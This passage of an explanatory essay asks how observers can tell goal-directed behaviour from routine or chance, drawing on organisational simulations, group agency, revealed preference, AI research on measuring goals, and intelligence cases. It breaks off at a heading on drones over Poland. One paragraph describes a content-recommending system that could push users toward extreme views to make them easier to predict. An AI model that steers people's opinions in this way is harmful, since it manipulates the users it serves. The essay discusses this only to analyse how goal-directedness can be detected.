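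Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten choices, ten decision makers and 20 problems. Problems attach to choices and make them harder, while decision makers supply effort. The organisation makes a choice once the decision makers have put in enough effort to meet the total required by the problems attached to it.

In an invented example, two problems that each need 3 units of effort are attached to a choice, and people have supplied 4 units so far. The choice needs 6, so it is stuck. If both problems move to another choice, the first one needs no more effort and is made at once, but neither problem has been solved. The paper calls this a decision by flight. In a decision by oversight, people make the choice quickly while the problems are attached to something else. A decision by resolution is the only kind in which people work on the problems until they solve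 them.

Cohen and colleagues ran the program with varied workloads and rules about who could take part in which choice. Flight and oversight were very common. Resolution was the usual style only in special conditions, such as when the workload was light or problems could not easily move. Important choices were also less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. Frequent decisions were therefore poor evidence that the simulated organisation was solving its problems.

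Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that the decision makers moved in lockstep. This can happen because the program sends each decision maker to whichever available choice looks closest to completion. If all ten can take part in every choice, they all make the same calculation and go to the same place, whereas the theory describes people drifting in and out. Solutions play an active part in the written theory, but in the program they are only a fixed number that scales people's effort. Bendor and colleagues concluded that the simulation and the theory were incompatible.

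Olsen replied in the same journal that their attempt to rescue the theory was alien to its spirit. He accused them of returning to tribal warfare between schools and of defining good political science too narrowly. He may be right about their standards, but the simulated decision makers still move together from one issue to the next. The simulation therefore gives little support to the theory, which has to rely on studies of real organisations. However, ten officials who moved together in this way would look as if they were following a plan, even if they shared only a rule for choosing meetings.

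### When a group deserves a purposive explanation

Groups may still have goals. People readily say that a jury wants to reach the right verdict or that a firm wants to enter a new market. But it is hard to specify what a group needs, beyond members who have goals, to have a goal of its own.

Consistency would be a good start, but it is harder than one might expect. Suppose three councillors must decide whether to build a flood wall. They agree that the town should build it if and only if a serious flood is likely and the wall would hold.

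| | Is a serious flood likely? | Would the wall hold? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each councillor is consistent, but if the council votes on all three questions, it will declare that a flood is likely and that the wall would hold, and then refuse to build it. This is called the discursive dilemma. A resident who read only the minutes might suspect that a developer had improperly influenced the council, although every vote was honest.

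Such contradictions needn't be rare. If each councillor were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the flood and the wall, a contradiction would arise in 6 of the 4³ = 64 possible cases, or about 9% of the time. Under the same assumption, the figure for very large groups is close to 25%. Real councillors talk to each other and share information, so these figures are only a rough guide.

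The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, when questions are linked like those about the wall, no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments while meeting three conditions. The rule must accept any consistent views the members may hold, count all members equally, and decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

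So a group that wants to be consistent has to treat some questions differently from others. The council could vote only on the flood and the strength of the wall, and let those two answers determine whether to build. It would then build the wall, although two of its three members are against it. Or it could vote only on building, decide against it, and have no agreed reason. It could also vote on all three questions, notice the contradiction, and decide which answer to change.

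In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group with working procedures of this kind can be an agent in its own right. It forms judgments and goals, acts on them, and keeps them consistent as new questions come up. The group consists only of its members, with no separate mind, but nobody can infer its view on a question just from its members' views on that question, as the example of the wall shows.

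By this standard, the American government was not much of an agent on missile defence in late 1967. McNamara and the Chiefs publicly contradicted each other about what the system was for, and Johnson, who could have made them settle it, said nothing. When presidents take an interest in such contradictions, they act as a correcting procedure themselves, which fits Krasner's point about attention. A purposive explanation can therefore be justified for a government's behaviour on one subject but not on another at the same time.

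A leading objection is that individuals do all the correcting. A councillor notices the contradiction, and the others agree to vote again because they want the council's decisions to be consistent. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) that we can explain what institutions do by the intentions of individuals and the roles they give one another. On this view, "the council wants to prevent flooding" is useful shorthand that doesn't require the council to have a goal of its own.

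List and Pettit can reply much as Dennett did to the Martians. Many different combinations of votes would have led the council to build the wall, and someone who followed only the individual votes would miss what those combinations have in common. The council may also keep protecting the town after all three councillors have retired. If it switches from walls to drains when engineers find that drains work better, its goal links episodes that no one member's plan covers, which is roughly what Bennett's unity condition requires.

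This reply seems good enough to justify speaking of a council's goals, whether or not they are anything more than the goals and roles of its members. It gives us less reason to trust what councils say they believe. Suppose the council votes only on whether a flood is likely and whether the wall would hold. Ben thinks a flood is likely, but he also thinks the wall would collapse and doesn't want to pay for it. He can stop the wall by voting "no" on the flood. The minutes will then record that the council thinks a serious flood unlikely, although two of its three members think the opposite. Anyone who uses that belief to explain why there is no wall will overlook Ben's real reason for voting "no".

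## Measuring whether a goal explains behaviour

Ben could hide his reason because the minutes fitted more than one explanation. Most records of behaviour fit several, so observers need a way to score competing explanations. A goal model predicts behaviour from an assumed goal and some competence in pursuing it, while a no-goal model predicts it from a fixed rule or chance. The goal is worth citing if the goal model predicts the behaviour better than the best no-goal model, by enough to justify its extra assumptions.

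Extra assumptions should count against an explanation because they can make any explanation fit. If someone invents a new wish to explain each thing a person does, the explanation will fit all of that person's past behaviour but predict nothing. One example is the explanation that the lectern stayed where it was because it wanted to.

### Patterns and exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares descriptions of data by their length. He shows several pictures of the same black and white stripes, each with a different number of random errors in its dots. To record a picture, someone can list every dot, or describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description yet.

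Listing 1,000 dots takes 1,000 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. If 1% of the dots don't fit the stripes, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 81 bits, and describing the stripes takes only a few more. At 10% the exceptions take about 469 bits, and at 25% about 811. At 50% they take 1,000, so describing the stripes saves nothing.

Goals can shorten a description in the same way. "She is walking to the station" replaces a long list of turns, and the observer only has to add the exceptions, such as a stop for coffee. If the exceptions take as much space as the original list, the goal explains nothing.

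Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few, and both descriptions might be shorter than listing the data in full. He didn't think there had to be a further fact about which was right.

*Real Patterns* treats a high-level model, such as a person's beliefs and desires, as a compressed version of everything the person does in detail. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates this view. There is something odd about calling the model a compressed version of every detail, because nobody could work out from "she wants to buy shares" which finger she dialled with. The goal compresses only a summary of her behaviour, and an observer has to choose that summary before measuring anything.

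### Ten steps north

Suppose a figure on a grid takes ten steps north. If it picked each step at random from four directions, the probability of this walk would be 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, so chance is a poor explanation. But the rule "always go north" and the goal-based explanation "go straight to the goal ten squares to the north" both give the walk a probability of 1, so the walk isn't evidence for one over the other.

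An observer who penalises explanations for their assumptions will prefer the rule. There are four rules of the form "always go one way", so each might start with a quarter of the belief that the observer gives to such rules. If the goal could be on any of 100 squares, each possible goal starts with a hundredth of the belief given to goals. The observer then favours the rule over the goal by 25 to 1, although both explain the behaviour much better than chance does.

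If a wall blocks the path, a figure that always goes north will keep walking into it, but one with a goal on the far side will go round. Both models can allow for slips by having the figure make the predicted move nine times out of ten and otherwise pick one of the other three directions at random. Suppose the only shortest route round the wall includes four sideways steps, and the figure takes them. The goal model gives each of these steps a probability of 0.9 and the always-north rule gives it 0.1/3, so each step favours the goal by 27 to 1. Together they favour it by 27⁴, or about 530,000 to 1. Combining this with the earlier odds of 25 to 1 against the goal leaves about 21,000 to 1 in its favour.

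A defender of the rule can patch it, for example by adding "turn right at a wall". But each patch makes the rule more complex, and a wall of a different shape may require another. The goal accounts for the behaviour at all the walls without any additions, which is a quantitative version of Bennett's unity condition. New walls also provide a better test than old ones, because it is easy to patch a rule to fit behaviour that has already been observed.

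### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general calculation. They call a system an agent if it pursues a goal and a device if it just reacts to its inputs, and they start by giving each possibility a probability of one half. After watching the system, the observer works out:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

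The test case is a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons, and the observer doesn't know how competent it is. If it is a device, it reacts only to its own last move and to what is in the square in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four moves available in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. The calculation averages over all of them. Most of the rules predict the wrong moves and lower the average, so the device explanation is penalised for its flexibility.

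The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower score is better. A score lower by 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as likely, and a score lower by 7 means it is about 1,100 times as likely.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
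| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of these results are as one would hope. The clumsy trip even gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led to it.

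The triangle that switched balloons is more worrying. It is classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used a model that allows agents to change goals. If its goal is assumed to be fixed, its score as an agent is 92.1, and it is classified as a device by a very large margin. The classification therefore depended on whether the observer had considered that the goal might change. Governments change their goals quite often, so an analyst who assumes one fixed goal could easily mistake a change of policy for bureaucratic habit.

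For the random path, the calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but neither description fits well. A model that gave every direction a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 and beat both. That model wasn't included as a separate option, and the two probabilities have to add up to 1, so the better of two poor descriptions got a high probability. The observer of Heider and Simmel's disc who considered only goals had the same problem.

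Setting the penalties also takes some judgement. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we penalise devices for computing time but let agents plan without penalty, everything may start to look like an agent. One remedy they suggest is to double the penalty for the length of agents' goals.

### Shoppers who pass by chance

Economists have long faced this problem when studying shoppers. In the 1930s, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could learn what people prefer from what they buy, without asking them. This idea, called revealed preference, leads to a test of whether any consistent set of preferences could explain a person's purchases.

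Suppose a shopper spends £6 a week on coffee and buns. In the first week a coffee costs £1 and a bun £2, and the shopper buys three buns. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys three coffees. Three coffees would have cost only £3 in the first week, so the shopper apparently preferred three buns to three coffees. But three buns would have cost only £3 in the second week, which suggests the opposite preference.

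This is a contradiction only if the shopper always prefers more to less. *GARP for Kids*, named after the generalised axiom of revealed preference, explains that without this assumption the shopper might be indifferent between the two bundles, and then neither choice would be irrational.

Passing this test is weak evidence of consistent preferences, because a shopper who picks a random point on each budget line, with fractions of a coffee allowed, would usually pass too. The two choices contradict each other only if each would have left money over in the other week. This happens when the shopper buys fewer than two coffees in the first week, out of a possible six, and more than two in the second, out of a possible three. Each has a probability of 1/3, so a random shopper fails with probability 1/9 and passes eight times out of nine. Seeing someone pass should therefore raise the odds that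 they have consistent preferences, rather than choosing at random, by a factor of only 9/8.

The economist Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that researchers report how often random choices would fail, as a measure of the test's power. Here the power is 11%. Ten separate pairs of weeks like these would raise it to 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%. Power is zero if a household gets richer every year and can always afford everything it could have bought the year before, because its budget lines never cross and no choice can contradict another.

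Allowing for small mistakes reduces the test's power further. Economists often ignore a contradiction unless the shopper could have saved more than, say, 10% of the budget. With that allowance, random choices in the coffee example fail it only about 7% of the time.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a score that takes this into account, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that the theory allows. If every shopper passes the coffee test, the score is 1 − 8/9 = 0.11. If 85% pass, it is −0.04, which is worse than chance. A theory that allows everything always scores zero. One that allows 5% of possible behaviour and fits 60% of people scores 0.55, and is far more informative although it is wrong about many more people. In 2011, Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied the measure to the spending of Spanish households. Nearly all the households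 passed, but nearly all random spending would have passed too.

Such tests usually assume rational choice until the data contradict it. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, instead assume that the shopper chooses at random, and accept approximately rational choice only if the data are inconsistent with random choice. With enough data, their test is practically certain to detect an approximately rational shopper. Random choice seems the right starting assumption for anyone who wants to claim that a goal explains behaviour.

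Random choice is a weak alternative to a goal, though, because people without a plan rarely choose at random. They are more likely to follow a habit, such as always spending half the money on coffee and half on buns. This habit passes the test at any prices, because it produces exactly the same choices as the goal of making x times y as large as possible. Changing the prices therefore can't distinguish the habit from the goal, just as no amount of open ground can distinguish "always go north" from a northern destination. Free coffee at work might distinguish them, because the shopper with the goal would then spend more of the £6 on buns, while the shopper with the habit would still split it in half.

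### Behaving as if

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker showed that random shoppers can look sensible as a group. In the coffee example, they buy an average of three coffees each in the first week, which is halfway along the budget line. When the price of coffee doubles, the halfway point falls to one and a half. Purchases fall as the price rises, as in textbook economics, even though no shopper has decided to buy less because of the price. The higher price has only reduced how much coffee they can afford. Gode and Sunder's random traders were similarly efficient because of a budget rule.

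Becker's result weakens the test of observing how behaviour changes with conditions. A crowd can adjust to a new price even if nobody in it has a goal, so the observer also needs to work out how much of the adjustment the constraints alone would produce.

Milton Friedman thought economists did not need to know whether a goal really explains behaviour. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, he argued that a theory's predictions matter more than the realism of its assumptions. The theory that an expert billiard player knows the mathematics of angles and friction may predict his shots very well, even though he does not know that mathematics. Friedman also suggested that leaves are positioned on a tree as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight and could move at once to a better position. This theory correctly predicts that leaves will be denser where there is more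 sun.

This is a good defence of using such models for prediction, but it doesn't show that the goal is there, and Friedman's own examples differ on this. If someone replaces the cushions on the billiard table, the player will miss a few times and then adjust. He really wants to pot the ball, and only the mathematics is fictional. If someone cuts down the tree next door, the theory about the leaves predicts that they will fill the new patch of sunlight immediately, but the tree will take months or years to grow into it. The two models could be equally accurate until conditions change, and only then could we tell which one included a real goal.

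### Telling goals from mistakes

Deciding which goal an actor has can be even harder than deciding whether it has one, because real actors make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot separate an actor's goals from its errors from behaviour alone.

One approach divides an actor into a reward and a planner. The reward gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner turns these values into behaviour. The planner includes all the actor's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour they produce together, and any reward can fit that behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

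Different explanations can predict the same behaviour everywhere. For example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese might like cheese and be good at finding it. It might also hate cheese but be so bad at avoiding it that it always picks the worst option. It might want nothing and move by habit, or it might want, at every moment, to make exactly the move it makes.

Inverse planning has this problem too. Its usual formula, e^(βv), multiplies the actor's reliability, β, by how well an action serves the goal, v, so reversing the signs of both leaves the result unchanged. Observers avoid this problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that actors generally do what serves their goals. This assumption is sensible, but observers don't learn it from the data.

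A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The program for the cheese-hating mouse is barely longer than the one for the cheese-loving mouse, because it adds only two minus signs. The programs for the mouse that wants nothing and the mouse that wants exactly what it does are probably shorter than either. Any explanation must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and these two contain almost nothing else. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

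They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They acknowledge that this claim about length is a conjecture, but even without it, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

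The result is less damaging than it may sound, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the actor would do in every situation and so has nothing left to predict. Most observers have seen only a few acts, and "it goes for cheese" may well help them predict the next one. But to help the actor, bargain with it or blame it, they need to know which goal it has. For example, the results of Operation Mongoose alone can't show whether officials were trying to remove Castro and doing it badly, or were competently keeping him in power.

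Nobody believes the second story, because we have the officials' papers and assume that people don't usually plot against their own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, since they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others have made mistakes. An ordinary example is that when a golfer misses a putt and groans, we assume the golfer meant to hole it.

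Looking inside the actor can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in to compare hands. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. Both motives lead to the same decision through different calculations. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and stays in when they are above half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's manner and stays in when they are below half, she wants to flatter him. This test works only if the observer can tell which part of her brain or program represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that can be hard.

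### Changing the consequences

An observer who can't look inside the actor may still be able to experiment on its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects, and they turn this definition into a procedure for such experiments.

In their example of the mouse on the icy floor, an experimenter could also leave the cheese alone and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three-quarters of the time instead of a quarter, and let the mouse learn this. The cheese is still probably on the right, but heading left is now the better way to reach it, so a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left.

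This shows that the mouse responds to how its steps affect its position, but it might want the position itself and not the cheese. The experimenter can check by giving out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If further changes to the ice then no longer affect the mouse's behaviour, it wanted the position only as a way to get cheese. A record of successful trips can't separate ends from means in this way.

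Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of Orseau and colleagues' method, which identifies agents by how well a goal compresses their behaviour. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to compress. And because the method considers only what a system actually does, it may count a rock as an agent if the rock perfectly blocks a pipe. The experiments avoid both problems by changing the consequences of behaviour, since even a single choice can change in response, while the rock will stay as it is.

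They also apply the procedure to systems that recommend content. Such a system might push people towards extreme views because extreme people are easier to predict. Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt and other researchers had earlier proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommendations. By their test, the system would therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, not merely as a side effect.

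The main weakness is that the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the diagram. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify being on a particular square as the mouse's goal. The procedure also classifies a variable as a decision or a goal only relative to the other variables in the diagram, and it provides no way to choose which variables to include.

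### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a degree instead, measuring how much better assuming a goal predicts behaviour than assuming random choice does.

Their mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. To build the goal model, they find the most random behaviour that achieves each level of success the mouse could reach. They use this maximum-entropy principle so that they assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it pursues it. They then choose the level that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour. In this case, the resulting model moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

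The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under random choice it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. A mouse would score zero if it moved at random or if its moves had no effect on whether it got the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried their measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the walker towards the cliff. The best possible walker scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares long (with four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9). Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, for much the same reason that Selten subtracts the share of possible behaviour that a theory allows. When the program could look for any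 goal that fitted the walker's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the walker always made for the nearest squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

The measure doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any mouse that does worse than chance could fix this. They also have to exclude a system's own actions from its possible goals. Otherwise any completely predictable system would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's mice.

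In the grid example, the figure that always goes north would also get the highest possible score, 10 × ln 4 = 13.9 for its ten steps, if the northern goal is straight ahead. It would get this score whether it has a goal or just follows a rule, because the measure compares the goal's predictions only with chance. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem that a false goal can predict behaviour well until conditions change. They suggest measuring again after experimental changes of the kind Kenton and colleagues use, but leave this for later work.

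### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these measures can be objective. Their first example is a mouse that wants cheese in a grid that contains none. The mouse has nothing to gain from any particular move, so it may wander just like a mouse that doesn't want cheese. The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues would give both mice a score of zero. This isn't much of an objection if zero means "no evidence", as MacDermott and colleagues say it should. It does matter if zero is read as "no goal", because the mouse, like a prisoner in a locked cell, may want something it has no way to get.

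A more serious problem is how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, to eat or to keep from other mice. These descriptions may all predict the same trip across the grid. Experiments can rule some of them out, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind, but there are always more possible descriptions than experiments to test them.

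Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, neither has a fixed environment to pursue its goal in. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the use of such measures on governments, which nearly always act with other governments in mind.

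They think it is hard to identify a system's goal by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to guess a network's task from its internal numbers, called weights. Because the guesses were no better than chance, they conclude that networks don't store their goals in any standard form.

That conclusion seems too strong for one experiment with very simple networks. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had some success with a related approach. They ask how much more likely behaviour would be if it came from pursuing a randomly chosen goal well than if the behaviour itself were chosen at random. In small artificial worlds, a program could partly distinguish the two kinds of behaviour, mainly from how often the behaviour led to staying in the same place. They also trained versions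 of a language model, Llama 2, with feedback on either one word-fragment in each text or all of them. A program could usually identify which training a version had received from the model's internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But they had assumed that sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed, so the program may have detected only a difference in training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. It compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, changes the environment in controlled ways, gives the agent tasks with several goals, and examines its internal representations. Combining them is sensible because changing the environment can reveal that the agent is following a fixed rule, and the internal evidence may help distinguish goals that lead to the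 same actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how a system's behaviour develops in realistic simulations instead of looking for a goal inside it. They don't object to the existing measures as tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them where those assumptions hold. But they argue that a score describes how well a particular model fits the system, not a property of the system alone.

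The score depends on the observer's choice of possible goals, rival models and range of conditions, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Once those are fixed, the system's behaviour determines which model predicts better. A car's speed similarly depends on whether it is measured relative to the road or to the car alongside, but it can be measured either way. Two observers who get different answers can compare their choices and look for a new condition in which their models make different predictions.

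## Judging a real case: evidence and the cost of each mistake

An experimenter can put a mouse on a new floor and see what it does, but nobody can send the same drones over the same border again on a night without jamming. Anyone judging a real incident therefore has to work from the evidence it left.

The observer first lists possible explanations, at least one of them mechanical, and then decides what each predicts, preferably before looking at the evidence. Jervis recommended this to governments because someone who knows what to expect will notice a surprise. For each fact, the observer then multiplies the odds of a plan by the ratio of the fact's probability under the plan to its probability under the rival explanation. A fact that is equally likely under both, like the German ships' course in 1940, leaves the odds unchanged, however sinister it looks.

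Jervis also thought that people explain awkward facts away more easily when the facts arrive one at a time, so it helps to set them out together. He wanted someone in government to argue for the unpopular explanation. In 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba, which meant that their cargo was bulky but light, as missiles are. He thought only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this. He admitted that such arrangements use resources and cause dissension.

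### Evidence that separates a plan from its rivals

One sign of a plan is that the actor gets round obstacles, like the figure on the grid that walked round a wall to reach its goal. But a river also flows round a boulder, and an actor with a real goal may give up because every other route takes too much effort.

By Allison's rule of inference, a break with routine needs an explanation. Suppose tax inspectors always visit firms in spring, but visit one newspaper in October, a week after it attacked the government. Routine doesn't explain the date, although a new computer system might. An unbroken routine doesn't rule out a plan, because planners can use a routine as cover. In 1973 Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel raised its readiness in the spring, at considerable expense, and no attack came. In October Egypt prepared a real attack, and Israel mistook the preparations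 for another exercise.

When parts of an actor work against each other, it is harder to believe that they share a plan. Beijing's eagerness for Blinken's visit counts against the idea that it sent a balloon to spoil the trip. Governments can also exploit this inference. According to Jervis, the Germans and the Japanese sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors, who could then mislead other governments in good faith.

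Without an inside source, the best evidence of intent is often what an actor does once somebody points out the effect. A man whose bath is leaking through the ceiling below will usually turn off the tap when his neighbour knocks. If the water keeps coming, the neighbour may reasonably start to suspect him of doing it on purpose. But people who cause damage by mistake sometimes deny it or carry on, because stopping would amount to admitting it. A large organisation may take weeks to pass a complaint to anyone who can act on it. And someone who meant the harm may stop at once because somebody has noticed.

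An actor that knowingly gives up a lot for something probably wants it, as Horelick and Rush argued about the more expensive Soviet missiles. This inference requires that the actor expected the loss. Shooting down flight 007 harmed Moscow a great deal, but that harm is weak evidence of what Moscow wanted. Also, the part of a government that chooses an act may not be the part that bears the loss.

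Concealment is easy to overrate as evidence of intent. Hiding something before an event suggests that the actor knew the event was coming, whereas hiding it afterwards may only show a fear of blame. If a driver covers his number plates before a crash, that is much stronger evidence that he meant to crash than if he panics and drives off afterwards. Armed forces keep nearly everything secret, so their secrecy is evidence only when it exceeds what is normal for them.

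Internal records come closest to showing the goal. However, officials write minutes with later readers in mind, and having a plan on file doesn't mean anyone has decided to carry it out. In 1930, American planners completed War Plan Red, a plan for war against the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. A Canadian spy who read it might have wrongly concluded that the United States had decided to invade.

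Several of these signs can have the same cause. A careless crew tends to neglect its equipment, miss warnings and lie afterwards. An observer who multiplies the ratios for all three signs as if they were independent counts the same carelessness three times.

### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is a common rule of thumb that one should never attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. It is named after Robert Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania, whose version appeared in Arthur Bloch's second *Murphy's Law* book in 1980. The idea is older. In Robert Heinlein's story *Logic of Empire* (1941), one character tells another that he has blamed villainy for conditions that simply result from stupidity. The hero of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) writes that misunderstanding and lethargy perhaps do more harm in the world than cunning and malice, and that the last two are certainly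 rarer.

That addition turns the razor into a claim about base rates. If stupidity and malice explain the facts equally well, the more likely cause is the one that is more common in similar cases. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that there are roughly 150 to 200 faults in undersea cables a year worldwide, most of them caused by fishing and anchors. Someone who knows only that an anchor has cut a cable should therefore first suspect a mistake. But in other cases malice is more common. When an email that seems to come from a bank asks for a password, fraud is more likely than an innocent mistake by the bank.

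The razor works worst against an adversary who benefits from looking clumsy. Suppose, with invented figures, that anchors accidentally damage five cables a year in one sea, and that a hostile state deliberately damages a sixth and makes it look like an accident. An observer who always applies the razor will be right in five cases out of six but will miss every attack. If the state increases its attacks to five a year, half the cases will be deliberate, and the observer will still attribute all of them to stupidity.

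The state will find the yearly total harder to disguise. If accidents happen independently and average five a year, the chance of ten or more in one year is only about 3%. A jump like that is suspicious, although it could also mean that older and worse-maintained ships have started using the route.

Hanlon's razor also leaves out motives other than malice and stupidity. If repairs would cost more than the likely fine, a shipowner who knowingly sends out a ship with a loose anchor is neither malicious nor stupid.

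### What each mistake costs

An official may weigh all this and conclude that an incident was probably an accident. It doesn't follow that the official should treat it as one. Let p be the probability that the act was deliberate, F the cost of a false attribution and M the cost of a missed purpose. Treating the act as deliberate has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and treating it as an accident has an expected cost of pM. Treating it as deliberate is therefore cheaper when

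p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm (F = 1) and a missed attack does 9 (M = 9). The threshold for treating an incident as an attack is then a probability of 0.1. An official who puts the probability of an attack, p, at 0.2 thinks an accident is four times as likely, but treating the incident as an attack still has the lower expected harm, 0.8 compared with 1.8 for letting it pass.

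Each possible response has its own threshold. Jailing an innocent sailor does much more harm than sending out a patrol ship by mistake. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that means F = 10 and M = 1, so the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91. With p at 0.2, a government can send the patrol ship and leave the sailor free without being inconsistent.

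Jervis made a similar point in his eighth hypothesis, that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He thought statesmen had more often wrongly believed that others were planning major acts against them than they had been taken in by an aggressor. One reason he gave is that some officials regard suspicion as their job. But he added that leaders might not gain by correcting this bias, because trusting a hostile state can do far more harm than suspecting a friendly one.

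An official who acts on this reasoning still has to estimate the probabilities without being influenced by how much harm each mistake would do. In the winter of 1939, Finns argued over a Soviet demand for a military base. According to Jervis, those who expected grave consequences from agreeing also believed that Moscow would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought Finland could safely make concessions believed that Moscow would fight if it had to. The harm a base would do to Finland had little bearing on whether Moscow was bluffing, so at least some Finns had probably let one judgement influence the other. The official who sends out the patrol ship when p is 0.2 could make a similar mistake by later remembering the incident as an attack, and so being too suspicious of the next one.

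Suspecting others of hostility can also make them hostile. Jervis describes how a state that means no harm tends to assume that everyone else can see this, so when others take precautions against it, it attributes their behaviour to hostile motives and responds in kind. Few British officials before the First World War could see their country as a threat, but Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, wrote in 1907 that the Empire must look to foreigners like a giant sprawling over the globe, with "gouty fingers and toes" that nobody could approach without making it scream.

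The risk of such a spiral increases F. If reprisals raise the total harm of a false accusation from 1 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the official with p at 0.2 should not make the accusation. But Jervis did not think every conflict was a spiral. He complained that writers who saw the Cold War as one had little evidence for assuming that Soviet aggression was really motivated by fear.

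Wikisum's *Jervis*, an anonymous student summary of his 1988 essay, contrasts the spiral with a model based on the Second World War, in which aggressors underestimate how willing others are to fight. In that situation, letting an incident pass may invite a worse one, which increases M. Officials often can't tell which situation they are in, but they can look for responses that make sense in both, such as guarding a border better without accusing anyone.

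### Drones over Poland

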